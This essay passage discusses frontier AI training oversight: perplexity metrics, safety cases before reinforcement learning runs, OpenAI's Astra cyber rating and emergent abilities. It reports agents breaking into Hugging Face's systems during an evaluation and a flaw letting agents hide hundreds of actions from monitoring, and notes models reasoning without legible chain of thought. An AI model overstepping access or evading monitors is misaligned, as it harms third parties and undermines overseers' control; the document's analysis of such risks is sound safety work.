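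Perplexity can also favour a less accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. For example, a model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 60% confident has a perplexity of 1.81. One that gets 90% right and is always 99.9% confident has a worse perplexity, 2.00, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Microsoft's head of AI objects that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article adds that Pachocki has suggested neither a first limit nor a date.

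### Judging risk while training is under way

OpenAI has also begun to treat the training run as needing its own safety review. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called for stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

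Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that such a case could justify development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

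The practice has since become more concrete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October, after a further pause, with the models cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

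ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent assessors will get access to OpenAI's internal material, including model snapshots, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

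Reviewing the run is a sensible response to R1-Zero, because the ability became visible during reinforcement learning, however little that training cost. But someone writing a safety case before a run can't know what the model will be able to do by the end, so the case has to rest largely on containing and monitoring the model. Both methods have weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the problem in its production safeguards. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought, partly because models have become much smarter without writing their reasoning down.

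### Surprising the public, and surprising the developer

People who warn that a critical ability could appear unexpectedly may mean that it would surprise the public, the developer before a training run begins, or the developer during the run. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Reasoning models clearly surprised the public. Pachocki writes that OpenAI got the first results that made it confident about scaling them up in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. It released o1-preview more than a year later. DeepSeek mentioned in its December 2024 report on V3 that it had used one of its R1 models to help train V3, so it had a working reasoning model before outsiders could download V3-Base. Telling people about these results would have closed the gap between what the companies and the public knew, while better tests on the base model would have narrowed it only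 a little.

The results of a run are also likely to differ from what a developer expected beforehand, at least in the size of the change. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Methods for predicting improvement from a base model alone are still weak, and weakest for problems the model never solves.

R1-Zero is much weaker evidence that a developer would be surprised during the training run. Its AIME score climbed over thousands of steps, and the late jump came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. Anyone who tested the model every few hundred steps would have seen the ability developing.

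Astra is a less reassuring example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests from the past few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. It confirmed the rating 25 days later. OpenAI found out before release and had time to slow down. But its public account suggests that the evidence became compelling within days, so a developer that tested only at the end of training could have had a dangerous model running for weeks without knowing it. OpenAI did not say in the statement what it had expected.

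A smooth curve can also hide an abrupt change in what a model can do. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and the model's reliability on each rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 1% to 12% and then to 36%. Tests of individual steps would show steady progress, but tests of complete attacks would show almost no success and then a sharp rise. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls to about 0.7, and The Free Press Journal reports that he admitted OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

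All of this assumes that the people training the model are looking for danger and would report it. Once a base model is public, someone its developer doesn't know may do the next training run. DeepSeek, for example, has no way to monitor other people's training of V3-Base, as it could its own.
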